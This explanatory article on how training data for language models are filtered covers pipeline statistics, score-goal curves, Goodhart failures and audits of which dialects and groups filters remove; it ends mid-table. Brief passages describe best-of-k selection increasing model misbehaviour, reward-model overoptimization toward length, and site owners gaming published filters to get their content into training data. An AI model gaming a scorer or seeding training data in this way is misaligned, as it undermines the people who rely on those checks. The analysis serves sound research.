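# When training data are selected by one criterion and used for another goal: finding and fixing the mismatch

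## How training data are selected, and how a criterion can miss the goal

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of examples. Much of that collection comes from the web, and the organisations that train these models discard most of what they gather before training begins. Data selection means deciding what to keep. It happens many times for a single model, and the people deciding often work for different organisations with different aims.

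The most obvious reason to discard data is that training on it takes so much computing. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar et al., 2024) estimates that the archive most developers start from holds around 250 billion web pages, or 11 petabytes. Training on even a filtered part of it takes a lot of computing. The main training stage took more than 90% of the computing for Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Crawled text is also generally poor in quality, with a lot of spam, menus and repeated copies of the same page. Developers also exclude text that they are not allowed to use or do not want. The Olmo 3 team's crawler for academic PDFs obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers may fetch, and the team later removed 4.9% of the remaining PDFs because they exposed personal information.

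### Criterion, goal and mismatch

A *selection criterion* is the rule or score that decides which data, model outputs or features are kept. A *threshold* is the score at which an item starts to pass or fail. A *filter* applies a criterion with a threshold to a pool of data, and its *retention rate* for a given kind of item is the share of those items it keeps. The *downstream goal* is what the selected material is for, stated in a measurable form. For example, "the share of school science questions the model answers correctly" is specific enough, but "a useful model" is too vague.

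Albalak and colleagues define data selection as a function φ that takes a raw dataset *D*<sub>raw</sub> and returns a smaller one, *D* = φ(*D*<sub>raw</sub>), with the aim of maximising some objective *f*(*M*) for the model *M* trained on *D*. The function φ contains a utility function *v*, which gives each document *x* a number, and a mechanism that acts on that number, for instance "keep *x* if *v*(*x*) > 0.9". Developers compute *v* on single documents before training but can measure *f* only on a finished model, and nothing in the set-up ensures that selecting for high *v* will increase *f*. A *mismatch* is a case where selecting more strictly by the criterion fails to improve performance on the downstream goal, or makes it worse.

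### From the crawl to the finished model

Selection begins with the web crawl. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages. That is a fraction of the web, so its crawler ranks sites by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is, by links, to the core of the web. Nagel (2023) explained in *Mixture of questions*, a post on the organisation's mailing list, that a domain's rank determines how many of its pages the crawler samples. Model developers did not choose this threshold, which may keep pages on poorly connected sites from ever reaching their filters.

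Developers then extract the text and discard sites on blocklists of spam and adult domains. A small classifier predicts each document's language and gives a confidence score. Dataset builders choose different cutoffs for this score. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes an English collection with a cutoff of above 0.5, while *GneissWeb* (2025) reports a cutoff of at least 0.65 for the widely used FineWeb collection.

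Deduplication removes copies. Exact copies are common and easy to find, since identical texts give identical fingerprints. In *CuraWeb*, removing them cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, or 22.4% of the original number. To find near-copies, developers compare compressed fingerprints of overlapping word sequences and set a similarity above which two documents count as one. Deduplication also involves a choice about value. The Olmo 3 team cites evidence that a page with many copies tends to be slightly better, so removing the copies discards a weak signal of quality. The team accepted this loss and later repeated high-scoring documents on purpose.

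Rule-based filters select documents by counting features such as words and symbols. One common set of rules, named after DeepMind's Gopher model, keeps a document if it has between 50 and 100,000 words, at most one symbol for every ten words and at least two very common words such as "the". *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the FineWeb method to other languages, kept those thresholds the same for every language and changed only the definition of a word. It tuned other limits, such as average word length, for each language. A team that adopts a published rule also adopts a threshold that someone else chose for another corpus.

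Quality classifiers, which are applied after the rules, are models trained to tell a small trusted set of documents from ordinary web text. The trusted set for *Olmo 3* consisted of answers to instructions, explanations written for lay readers and chat transcripts, so a high "quality" score meant that a document resembled those. FineWeb-Edu instead used a large model to rate pages for educational value and trained a classifier to imitate the ratings. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that the team trained a small model on each version and chose 3 because it gave the best average across benchmarks. This ties the threshold to a measured goal, which many filters lack, but the goal was performance on that particular set of benchmarks. The same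 filter also raised the share of pages on education and history and lowered the share on business, law and entertainment.

Developers usually base safety filters more on written policy than on experiments. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline with a dedicated classifier for content that the developer's policy prohibits.

The data that pass these filters go into pretraining, the long stage in which the model learns to predict the next token. Fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of good answers, and the filters at this stage are often applied to text written by models. A judge model, a correctness check or a reward model (a model trained to predict which of several answers people would prefer) selects the answers to keep. Rejection sampling keeps only the top-ranked of several answers. The people who wrote the judge's instructions or collected the preferences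 set the threshold. All these decisions are made before deployment, when people begin to use the model for requests that the filters' designers may never have considered.

Each stage processes only the documents that earlier stages kept. The *Olmo 3* pipeline began with 252.6 billion web documents. Blocklists, rules and the language filter left 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion, so less than 4% of the original documents remained when the quality classifier was applied.

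### A pipeline from 2026

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes current practice in unusual detail. Beam is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, from the company Reflection. Reflection's team started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. They then sorted the pages by subject and built separate filters for each, whereas most pipelines would apply Gopher-style rules to all the pages at this stage.

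To find rules, the team had a judge model score several thousand sample documents per subject from 0 to 4. It then rated each candidate filter by how much the filter raised the average score for each unit of text it removed:

efficiency = (average score of what stays − average score of the whole pool) ÷ share of tokens removed

Removing documents at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Staff read samples of what the leading candidate rules would remove and keep, and sometimes chose a rule other than the top-ranked one. Classifiers then filtered every subject except mathematics. The amounts below are in trillions of tokens and exclude pages in other languages, which went through a similar process. The retention rate is the last amount divided by the first.

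| Subject of page | After sorting | After removing near-copies | After rules | After classifiers | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.862 | 0.552 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 35% |
| Code | 2.422 | 1.167 | 0.958 | 0.458 | 19% |
| Science and engineering | 6.913 | 3.992 | 3.376 | 2.291 | 33% |
| Other English | 100.815 | 46.956 | 14.868 | 6.691 | 7% |

The overall rate of about 9% would have hidden those differences. The team also found that the standard rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each technical subject in its final mixture, about 1.8 trillion altogether. Those rules were written for prose, and they presumably reject code and equations because these contain many symbols and few ordinary sentences. The figure measures lost text but doesn't show that losing it would make a model worse, and it relies on Reflection's own judgement that the text was worth having.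 Still, Reflection wanted a model good at code and reasoning, and the figure was reason enough for it to abandon the usual order of work.

### Three ways to miss the goal

Harmonic centrality only loosely tracks how useful a site is as training data. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, simulated crawls that could fetch only a tenth of the available pages, then counted the pages that various quality classifiers rated highly. Visiting the most central sites first collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many such pages as visiting sites at random, depending on the classifier. A crawler given each site's quality in advance would have collected 4 to 8 times as many.

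Those counts rest on classifier scores, which are themselves stand-ins. In an earlier simulation, summarised by Ostendorff, Yu and colleagues trained models on pages selected in different ways from the same pool. Fetching pages in order of how many links pointed to them gave 69.5% of the performance of an ideal selection, which was worse than the 78.1% from random order. A quality classifier gave 95.3%. Even a helpful score can do harm when it is applied too aggressively. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Gao from 2021 in which aggressive quality filtering made models worse on a wide range of tasks, because the score represented the real aim poorly.

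A filter can also remove material that the goal requires. A proofreading course, for example, could not teach proofreading if its exercises contained no misspellings. Developers face this problem when they filter toxic text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes a choice between a model that is better at identifying toxicity and one that produces less of it. A more accurate classifier would not solve this problem, because it would remove the needed examples more thoroughly.

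The score may also track something that nobody meant to select on. A radio producer who chooses callers with the clearest lines, just to get good sound, will hear less from places with poor reception. Wang and colleagues note that filters for toxic text have similarly reduced the share of text that is in dialect or mentions minority groups. Language can be one such hidden variable. Ostendorff found that a popular classifier trained on English examples gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005. Across all sites, the correlation between centrality and that score was negative (−0.083), but among English sites alone it was positive (+0.064). Both correlations are tiny, but the pooled one has the wrong sign for English sites.

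### Faults that look like a mismatch

Some filters apply a sensible criterion badly, and language identification is the clearest case. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had speakers label web text in 109 languages, then tested eight popular identifiers on it and on five other test sets. None did well on every kind of text, and the usual tests overstated accuracy on web pages for many languages. Even in English, identifiers do worse on social media posts and non-standard varieties. True accuracy may be even lower, since annotators mostly saw text that an existing identifier had already assigned to their language. Asking whether a perfect filter would still miss the goal helps separate a badly applied criterion from a mismatched one. A perfect identifier would keep English dialects in an English dataset, so the remedy is a better identifier, but a model would still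 be short of toxic examples to learn from even if its toxicity filter were perfect. A toxicity filter can have both problems if it also marks harmless dialect as toxic.

A shortage of data can also make a model worse as the filter gets stricter. Reflection's team divided its English web pages into twenty tiers by quality score and drew a fixed amount of training text from the top few, so keeping fewer tiers meant repeating each page more often. The smallest test model did best with the top three tiers, and the largest did best with the top six. For the real run, which was much larger still, the team kept nine. If it had kept only three, it might have blamed a disappointing result on the score, even though the score ranked pages well enough and the problem was a shortage of high-scoring pages. A fair test therefore compares the filtered data with a random selection of the same size.

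A goal can also change after the data have been selected. Common Crawl set out to give researchers a broad sample of the web, years before language models became its best-known use. Ostendorff found almost no relation between how fully it crawls a site and how good the site is for training (a correlation of −0.08 across 5.7 million sites), and called the misalignment "expected rather than a defect". The result looks like a mismatch when judged by today's goal, but the criterion suited the original one. The natural remedy is to select again from the raw pool, but this works only for material that somebody kept. Ostendorff estimates that in one crawl from early 2024, the crawler had discovered about 58 million high-quality pages that it never collected. This estimate assumes that a site's unfetched pages resemble its fetched ones.

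## Predicting before training whether a filter will serve the goal

The final test of a filter is to train a model on the data it keeps. Before training, a team can forecast the result with far less work by labelling a small sample of the pool and checking how the selection score relates to each purpose the data will serve. Guessing at this relation is unreliable. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, academic and biomedical text ranked among the lowest in quality, yet question answering in those fields gained the most from quality filtering. Books ranked among the highest, yet filtering a web dataset for quality improved question answering in every field except books.

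### The score–goal curve

The *score–goal curve* gives the average value of the downstream goal among items that have a given score. If *S* is an item's score and *G* is its value for the goal, the curve is *g*(*s*) = E[*G* | *S* = *s*], the average of *G* over items whose score is *s*. Each use of the data has its own curve, and drawing them takes four steps:

1. List every intended use of the data, or of the model trained on them, including uses by other teams.
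2. Write a measurable goal for each use.
3. Take a random sample from the pool before filtering, and label each item for its value to each goal.
4. Sort the sample by score, divide it into equal groups (ten, for instance), and plot each group's average label against its average score.

A charity might want a model to answer pupils' science questions and sort messages sent to its helpline. Its goals could be the share of questions the model answers correctly and the share of messages it sorts correctly. Nobody can measure either share on a single web page, so the labels have to be stand-ins. Labellers could rate from 0 to 4 how well a page explains something a science question might ask about, and how closely its style resembles an informal message. If the charity filters for educational quality, the explanation ratings will probably rise with the filter's score, and the style ratings may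 well fall.

Some scores describe an audience rather than a level of quality, and it helps to separate the two when listing uses. The scorer in *Edu-QuRating* (2026) rates web pages on six dimensions, but the filter built on it uses only factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. The other ratings, such as suitability for primary schools, are used as labels to find material for particular readers. To pass the filter, a page must score above the median on all three quality dimensions. That would keep an eighth of the pool if the three scores were independent, and it keeps more if they are positively correlated.

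The average goal value of the filtered data is the curve's average height over the items that the filter keeps. Raising the threshold slightly therefore helps if the items it removes are worse, on average, than the ones that remain. Stricter filtering keeps improving the average if the curve rises throughout, makes no difference if the curve is flat, and lowers the average if the curve falls throughout. If the curve rises to a peak and then falls, the best threshold is somewhat below the peak, at the score where the curve's height equals its average height over the items with higher scores.

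### When score and goal follow a normal distribution

If score and goal are jointly normal (the familiar bell curve, in two dimensions), a single number describes the whole relation: their correlation, *r*. With both measured in standard deviations from their means, the curve is the straight line *g*(*s*) = *rs*. A filter that keeps the top share *p* of the pool raises the average score by some number of standard deviations, *i*. It therefore moves the average goal by *r* times as much:

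shift in the goal's mean = *i* × *r* × (standard deviation of the goal)

The number *i* is the height of the bell curve at the threshold divided by *p*. For the top half, the height is 0.399, so *i* = 0.399 ÷ 0.5 = 0.798. For the top tenth, the height is 0.1755, so *i* = 0.1755 ÷ 0.1 = 1.755. Animal breeders call *i* the selection intensity. Walsh's lecture notes, *Short-Term Selection Response* (2020), tabulate it and give the same formula, with an animal's inherited value as the goal and some measurement of the animal or its relatives as the score. Filters that use a quality classifier typically keep a chosen top fraction of the pool, as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes, so a team using one knows *i* before it labels any pages.

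Suppose that the charity's labels give a correlation of 0.3 between educational score and usefulness for science questions, and −0.2 between the score and usefulness for sorting messages. The formula gives these shifts, in standard deviations of each goal:

| Share of pool kept | Selection intensity *i* | Science questions (*r* = 0.3) | Helpline messages (*r* = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.798 | +0.24 | −0.16 |
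| 20% | 1.400 | +0.42 | −0.28 |
| 10% | 1.755 | +0.53 | −0.35 |
| 5% | 2.063 | +0.62 | −0.41 |
| 1% | 2.665 | +0.80 | −0.53 |

Keeping the top 10% helps one use by 0.53 and harms the other by 0.35. Changing the threshold can't remove this conflict, because both shifts are multiples of *i* and grow or shrink together. If the charity weights the two uses by importance, the filter does more good than harm at any threshold, provided science questions carry more than 40% of the weight. Stricter filtering also has diminishing returns. Going from the top half to the top 1% discards 98% of the remaining pages but only slightly more than triples the effect.

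These are shifts in the average label of a page, and they don't translate directly into points of accuracy for the finished model. They are most useful for predicting the direction of an effect and comparing filters.

Selective breeding also has such side effects. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, wrote that selecting for one trait "almost always leads to changes in others". According to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, breeders selected dairy cows largely on milk production and expected better management to make up for any loss of fertility, but fertility declined markedly. A team that counts on fine-tuning to restore whatever its pretraining filter removes is making a similar assumption.

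### Picking the best of several answers

Rejection sampling has no fixed threshold, because an answer only has to outscore the other answers to the same prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove a result for this case that doesn't assume normal distributions. A model independently writes *k* answers to one prompt, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Let *η*(*s*) be the share of answers with score *s* that misbehave, as the team defines misbehaviour. This is a score–goal curve for something the team wants less of.

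Their Proposition 3.2 concerns a curve that never falls as the score rises. The selected answer is then at least as likely to misbehave as a single answer taken at random, and its chance of misbehaving never shrinks as *k* grows. If the curve never rises, both conclusions reverse. The proof is short:

1. The procedure looks only at the scores. Once the scores are fixed, the selected answer is therefore a typical answer with the best score, and it misbehaves with probability *η*(best score).
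2. The first of the *k* answers is simply a random answer from the model. It misbehaves with probability *η*(first score).
3. The first answer is one of the candidates, so the best score is at least as high as the first score. Since *η* never falls, *η*(best score) is at least as high as *η*(first score).
4. Step 3 holds for every set of *k* answers the model could write, so it also holds on average. The two averages are the selected answer's chance of misbehaving and a random answer's chance.
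5. Adding one more answer can only raise the best score or leave it unchanged. The same is then true of *η*(best score), so the chance of misbehaving cannot shrink as *k* grows.

Africa and Mani argue slightly differently, by comparing the distribution of the best score with that of a single score. They state the result as a strict "greater than" in the main text but as "at least as high" in the appendix theorem. The weaker wording is correct, since a flat curve gives equality. The increase is strict only if the curve rises somewhere among the scores that the answers receive and there is more than one answer to choose from.

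Suppose half of a model's answers get a low score and half get a high score. Misbehavior occurs in 10% of the low-scoring answers and 30% of the high-scoring ones, so it occurs in 20% of answers overall. If we sample two answers at random and keep one with the highest score, the kept answer has a high score three times out of four, so it shows misbehavior 25% of the time. With four answers, the rate is 28.75%, and with more it approaches 30%, the rate among high-scoring answers.

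The proposition applies to one prompt at a time, and a curve that pools many prompts can slope in the opposite direction from the curves for individual prompts. A scorer might give low scores to every answer on difficult prompts, where misbehaviour is common. The pooled curve would then fall as the score rises, even if the higher-scoring answers to each prompt were worse. The proposition also doesn't cover a curve that changes direction, where choosing among a few answers may help and choosing among many may hurt. It describes only the selected answers, not the model later trained on them. In Africa and Mani's experiments, the trained models' behaviour changed considerably even though most of the curves were nearly flat.

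### Four ways a good score can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives simple mathematical models of them in which someone keeps every option whose measured score is above a threshold, as a filter does.

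In the **regressional** case, a score equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Garrabrant gives the example that height helps in basketball, but the tallest person is rarely the best player. In data selection, a classifier of educational value will overrate some pages, and those pages will be overrepresented among its top scorers. The top pages are worse than their scores suggest, although still better on average than pages with lower scores. This kind of error makes a filter less useful but not harmful, and it can also distort a forecast. Garrabrant suggests selecting with one measure and estimating the true value with a second whose errors are independent of the first. The labels for a score–goal curve can be that second measure, but only if they don't come from the same model whose ratings the score imitates.

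How much harm such errors do depends on their distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors have only a weak effect. But if very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal, score and goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. Suppose 1% of a pool is worthless template pages that outscore everything else. They make up 2% of the top half and 10% of the top tenth, but half of the top fiftieth. A correlation calculated over the whole pool could easily fail to reveal this problem.

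An **extremal** failure occurs when a relation that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this with the difference between interpolating within known data and extrapolating beyond them, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the change is sudden.

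The experiment that Wang and colleagues cite as a warning about aggressive filtering is probably an example. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) used a quality classifier whose trusted set was a web collection. Gao set the filter to discard between 41% and 93% of the pages and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of text from each setting. As the filter discarded more, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell. Since every model had the same amount of text, a shortage of data can't explain the fall. The best setting also differed between tasks, so it makes sense to draw a separate curve for each use.

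Gao attributes the decline to regressional Goodhart, but in its simplest form that mechanism would only have slowed the improvement. A second experiment suggests something closer to extremal Goodhart. The share of book-like pages in the filtered data stayed roughly constant until the filter was discarding about 60% of the pool, and then dropped sharply. Pages resembling medical abstracts followed a similar pattern. The score may have separated junk from decent prose quite well, but among decent pages it may have mostly measured resemblance to the trusted collection.

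A **causal** failure occurs when someone raises a score in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, pages with headings and exercises might score well because careful teachers tend to write them. If a team then has a language model add headings and exercises to poor pages, the scores will rise but the explanations will be no better. According to Garrabrant, this failure doesn't occur when people only choose among existing items by their score, so it can affect a pipeline that rewrites pages but not an ordinary filter.

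*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term more broadly. In its example, informative answers are both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length. Selecting by the model's score then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a regressional or extremal failure, because nobody altered the answers. Labelling a sample of high-scoring answers would reveal the problem under either name, so the disagreement matters little for a forecast.

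**Adversarial.** People with other aims can adapt to a filter once they know what it selects for. Aspiring professional players might lie about their height, and a site owner who wants an advertisement in training data can add phrases that a published filter selects for. Garrabrant suggests that keeping a measure secret may help against ordinary adversaries. Publishers of open datasets can't easily do that, because publishing the filters is part of what makes the datasets open. A curve drawn from an earlier crawl also can't show how site owners will respond to a new filter.

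*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that, of the four categories, "adversarial" covers too much and "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is partly valid for data selection, where regressional error alone doesn't necessarily produce a mismatch. The categories still help in deciding how far to trust a forecast. A labelled sample will show regressional error, and also extremal failure if it has enough high-scoring items, but it can't show what will happen once someone starts changing the pages.

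### What the curve leaves out

A score–goal curve values each document separately, but a dataset's value isn't the sum of its documents' values. A tenth clear explanation of photosynthesis adds less than the first. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranked the text in an already filtered web dataset by quality and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on selections of different breadth, using 100 billion tokens for each model. The narrowest selection, which contained only the top-scoring text, produced the worst model. Its texts were also more alike than those in broader selections, judging by the distances between numerical representations of their meaning.

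In another comparison, the top 100 billion tokens by an average of four scores gave an average result of 0.586 on five benchmarks, compared with 0.632 for a random sample of the whole dataset and 0.637 for a sample from the top 700 billion tokens. He and colleagues got their best result, 0.660, by constructing the four scores to be uncorrelated and taking the top pages on each score separately. They attribute the poor result of the strictest selection to its lack of variety. It could also have done poorly because the highest-scoring pages were less useful individually, but the success of combining top pages from four uncorrelated rankings supports their explanation. A forecast should therefore account for the variety of the kept documents as well as the quality of each one.

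How useful a document is also depends on the model being trained. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on RefinedWeb, a less selective web dataset, at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The educational filter raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points for models with 240 million parameters and lowered it by 4.4 points for models with a billion. The documents were the same at both sizes, so no curve based on labels alone could have predicted the reversal.

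Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found a similar dependence using a broader measure, the error in predicting text from three reference datasets. They made five filtered versions of about 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, keeping between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens, and trained models of different sizes, repeating the data as often as it helped. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions continued to give lower error than the unfiltered text. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave lower error than all five. Adding extra pages with their words in random order, which any labeller would have rated close to worthless, even improved the 330-million-parameter model.

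The two kinds of model evaluate a page by different criteria. When computing power is scarce, a team has to choose which pages to train on, so comparing their average value makes sense. When the team has enough computing power to train on everything several times, it only matters whether a page adds anything. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, with a pool of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered data would beat using a standard filter only after about 10<sup>30</sup> operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs, so the curve remains relevant to most pretraining. It is less suited to small, specialised pools that can be used many times to train a large model.

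Labelling is the most demanding part of the method, and the number of labels a team needs depends on the question. With 100 labelled pages, the margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.2, so a true value of −0.2 is barely distinguishable from zero. With 1,000, the margin is about ±0.06. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) avoids labelling by looking for documents on which existing models' prediction errors correspond to their benchmark results. That requires running every model on 900,000 documents, and the estimates can be noisy. In early trials, the noise made the selected data no better than a random selection.

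Even 1,000 randomly sampled labels give a poor estimate of the upper end of the curve, where a strict filter operates, because only about ten of those pages come from the top 1% of scores. If half of the ten are useful, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Scoring is usually much cheaper than labelling, so a team can score the whole pool, then label extra pages near and above the threshold. With 200 labelled pages from the top 1%, the margin shrinks to about seven points either way. The average within each score band is still valid under this kind of sampling, but an average for the whole pool has to weight each band by its true size. The team will also have to search for rare text that a use depends on, because if it appears on one page in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about one example.

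## Measuring which dialects, groups and topics a filter removes

A kind of text that appears on one page in a thousand can disappear from a dataset without noticeably changing any average that its developers monitor. A retention audit finds such text in the unfiltered pool and measures how much of it each filter keeps. The audit requires no training runs, so a team can do one before committing to a filter. Outsiders can also do one if the pool is public.

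### How to run the audit

1. Choose the groups. These can be dialects, topics, regions or the people a text mentions, and they should follow from the intended uses of the data. It's worth including text with an unusual layout, because a rule can affect a group without mentioning it. FineWeb's rules, as *GneissWeb* lists them, remove a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, which could easily catch song lyrics and chat logs.
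2. Find each group in the unfiltered pool, using a classifier, a list of names or terms, or what site owners write about themselves.
3. Run the filter and calculate each group's retention rate, with an interval.
4. Repeat this with other filters and other thresholds.
5. Have people read random samples of what the filter removed from each group and what it kept.

The interval in step 3 matters because rare groups yield small samples. If a filter keeps a share *p* of a group's *n* documents, the 95% Wilson interval, with *z* = 1.96, is

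(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a measured retention rate of 58% comes from 50 documents, the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 71%. With 1,000 documents, the range narrows to 55% to 61%. The formula also works for rates at or near 0% and 100%. When a filter keeps all 50 documents, the formula gives a range of 93% to 100%, whereas the simpler textbook formula gives a range of zero width.

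Both formulas treat documents as independent, but pages from the same website rarely are. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this by drawing whole websites at random with replacement, recalculating the rate, and repeating both steps perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of these rates gives the interval. An audit of sentences can draw whole documents in the same way.

### A word list applied to web pages

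*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports an early audit of this kind, on C4, a dataset that Google researchers made from a single Common Crawl snapshot. One of C4's filters removed every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list came from a search engine, which used it to keep those words out of autocomplete suggestions. Losing a harmless suggestion does very little harm, but losing a whole page because of one word can do much more.

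The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%) but 21% of the tokens, so the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the rest. Longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

To compare dialects, Dodge and colleagues used a classifier trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. It estimates how likely a text is to be in African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or another variety. The list removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, compared with 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned and 7.2% of those labelled as another variety.

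Dodge and colleagues found that only 31% of a sample of 100,000 documents removed by the blocklist belonged to largely sexual clusters. Other clusters covered medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms they tested, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. When they read a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. They recommended against using blocklists on web data.

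Unequal retention rates change a dialect's share of the data, and the effect compounds. Suppose that a dialect makes up 200 of every 10,000 documents, or 2%. At Dodge and colleagues' rates, a filter keeps 58% of those documents and 93.8% of the others:

| Filters applied | Dialect documents | Other documents | Dialect's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 9,800 | 2.00% |
| One | 116 | 9,192 | 1.25% |
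| Three | 39 | 8,088 | 0.48% |

The last row assumes that each filter removes the same proportion of whatever reaches it. But real filters overlap. For example, running the same word list a second time would remove nothing more. Measuring retention across the whole pipeline is therefore safer than multiplying rates from separate audits.

A blocklist can still suit a goal if wrongly removing documents does little harm. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment on whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves, which required removing nearly all such text. The keyword filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and the team replaced the flagged documents with a random sample of the unflagged ones. All the final models did about equally well on tests of general ability. The paper nonetheless describes this kind of filter as probably unsuitable for production models.

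### Filters for quality and language

A quality classifier can disadvantage some writers even without a list of forbidden words. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter used for OpenAI's GPT-3 and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher.

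Each of these effects was small. Doubling local home values was associated with an average score one percentage point higher, and all the characteristics of schools and their areas together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Topic made a much bigger difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, so some of the gap between schools could reflect what their students chose to write about. The scores didn't indicate accuracy either, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same.

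In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) identified groups from websites' "about" pages instead of guessing from writing style. They extracted topics and the owners' occupations and locations from the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, then tested ten filters on another page from each site. The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. Many of the low-scoring pages were product lists that probably relied on pictures.

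One study compared two thresholds for filters that give a continuous score. The first removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, and the second kept only the highest-scoring tenth. A version of the GPT-3 filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages at the first threshold and kept 38% of news correspondents' pages at the second. An audit at only one threshold would have missed one of these effects.

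One language filter, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a check for English. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and on others the filter misclassified names of people, places and products.

Lucy and colleagues found that the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages (Gopher's rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'). They had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. They also found no significant relation between a country's scores and its GDP.

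### One dialect in twelve datasets

The most extensive audit of a single dialect is by Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*. They searched 12 open datasets for what they call African American Language, using the same classifier as Dodge and colleagues. The dialect made up 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, 0.007% in RedPajama, 0.03% in FineWeb, 0.07% in C4, and 0.12% in both RefinedWeb and Dolma. The highest share was 0.18%, in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, but that figure is only a rough guide because the counts printed beside it give 0.39%.

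Most of these datasets differ in their sources as well as their filters, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean that a filter was harsh. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu make a better comparison because FineWeb-Edu is a filtered version of FineWeb. The dialect's share is about 30 times lower in FineWeb-Edu, which suggests that the educational filter kept these documents about a thirtieth as often as other documents. For C4, the counts before and after the blocklist was applied imply that it removed 37% of documents in the dialect, somewhat less than Dodge and colleagues' 42% but far above the overall removal rate of 7.6%.

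Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality. They took documents from RedPajama-v2 that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be in African American Language, and an equal number that it rated at least 80% likely to be in White Mainstream English. They put each filter's scores on a common scale and compared the averages for the two dialects. Thirteen of the 16 filters scored African American Language lower. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good writing, which is surprising because Wikipedia is formal.

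These are differences in average scores, not retention rates. When a filter keeps the top tenth of a pool, a group's retention rate depends on how many of its documents score very high, and two groups with different averages can have similar numbers of top scorers. Length may explain part of the gap. The African American Language documents were about a third shorter on average, and Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the model-based filters they tested give longer pages higher scores.

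Scores also varied with the source of the text. When Deas and colleagues ran the 16 filters on conversation transcripts, tweets and hip-hop lyrics, 11 scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. Transcripts of everyday speech are scarce online, so even a lenient filter would leave few of them in a dataset.

### When the dialect classifier is wrong

All the dialect figures above depend on a classifier, which Deas and colleagues checked against human judgement. Three native speakers of African American Language with backgrounds in linguistics read 1,054 C4 texts that the classifier had assigned to the dialect. They recorded whether each text contained recognisable features of the dialect.

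| Classifier's probability | Documents in C4 | Share in which annotators found the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
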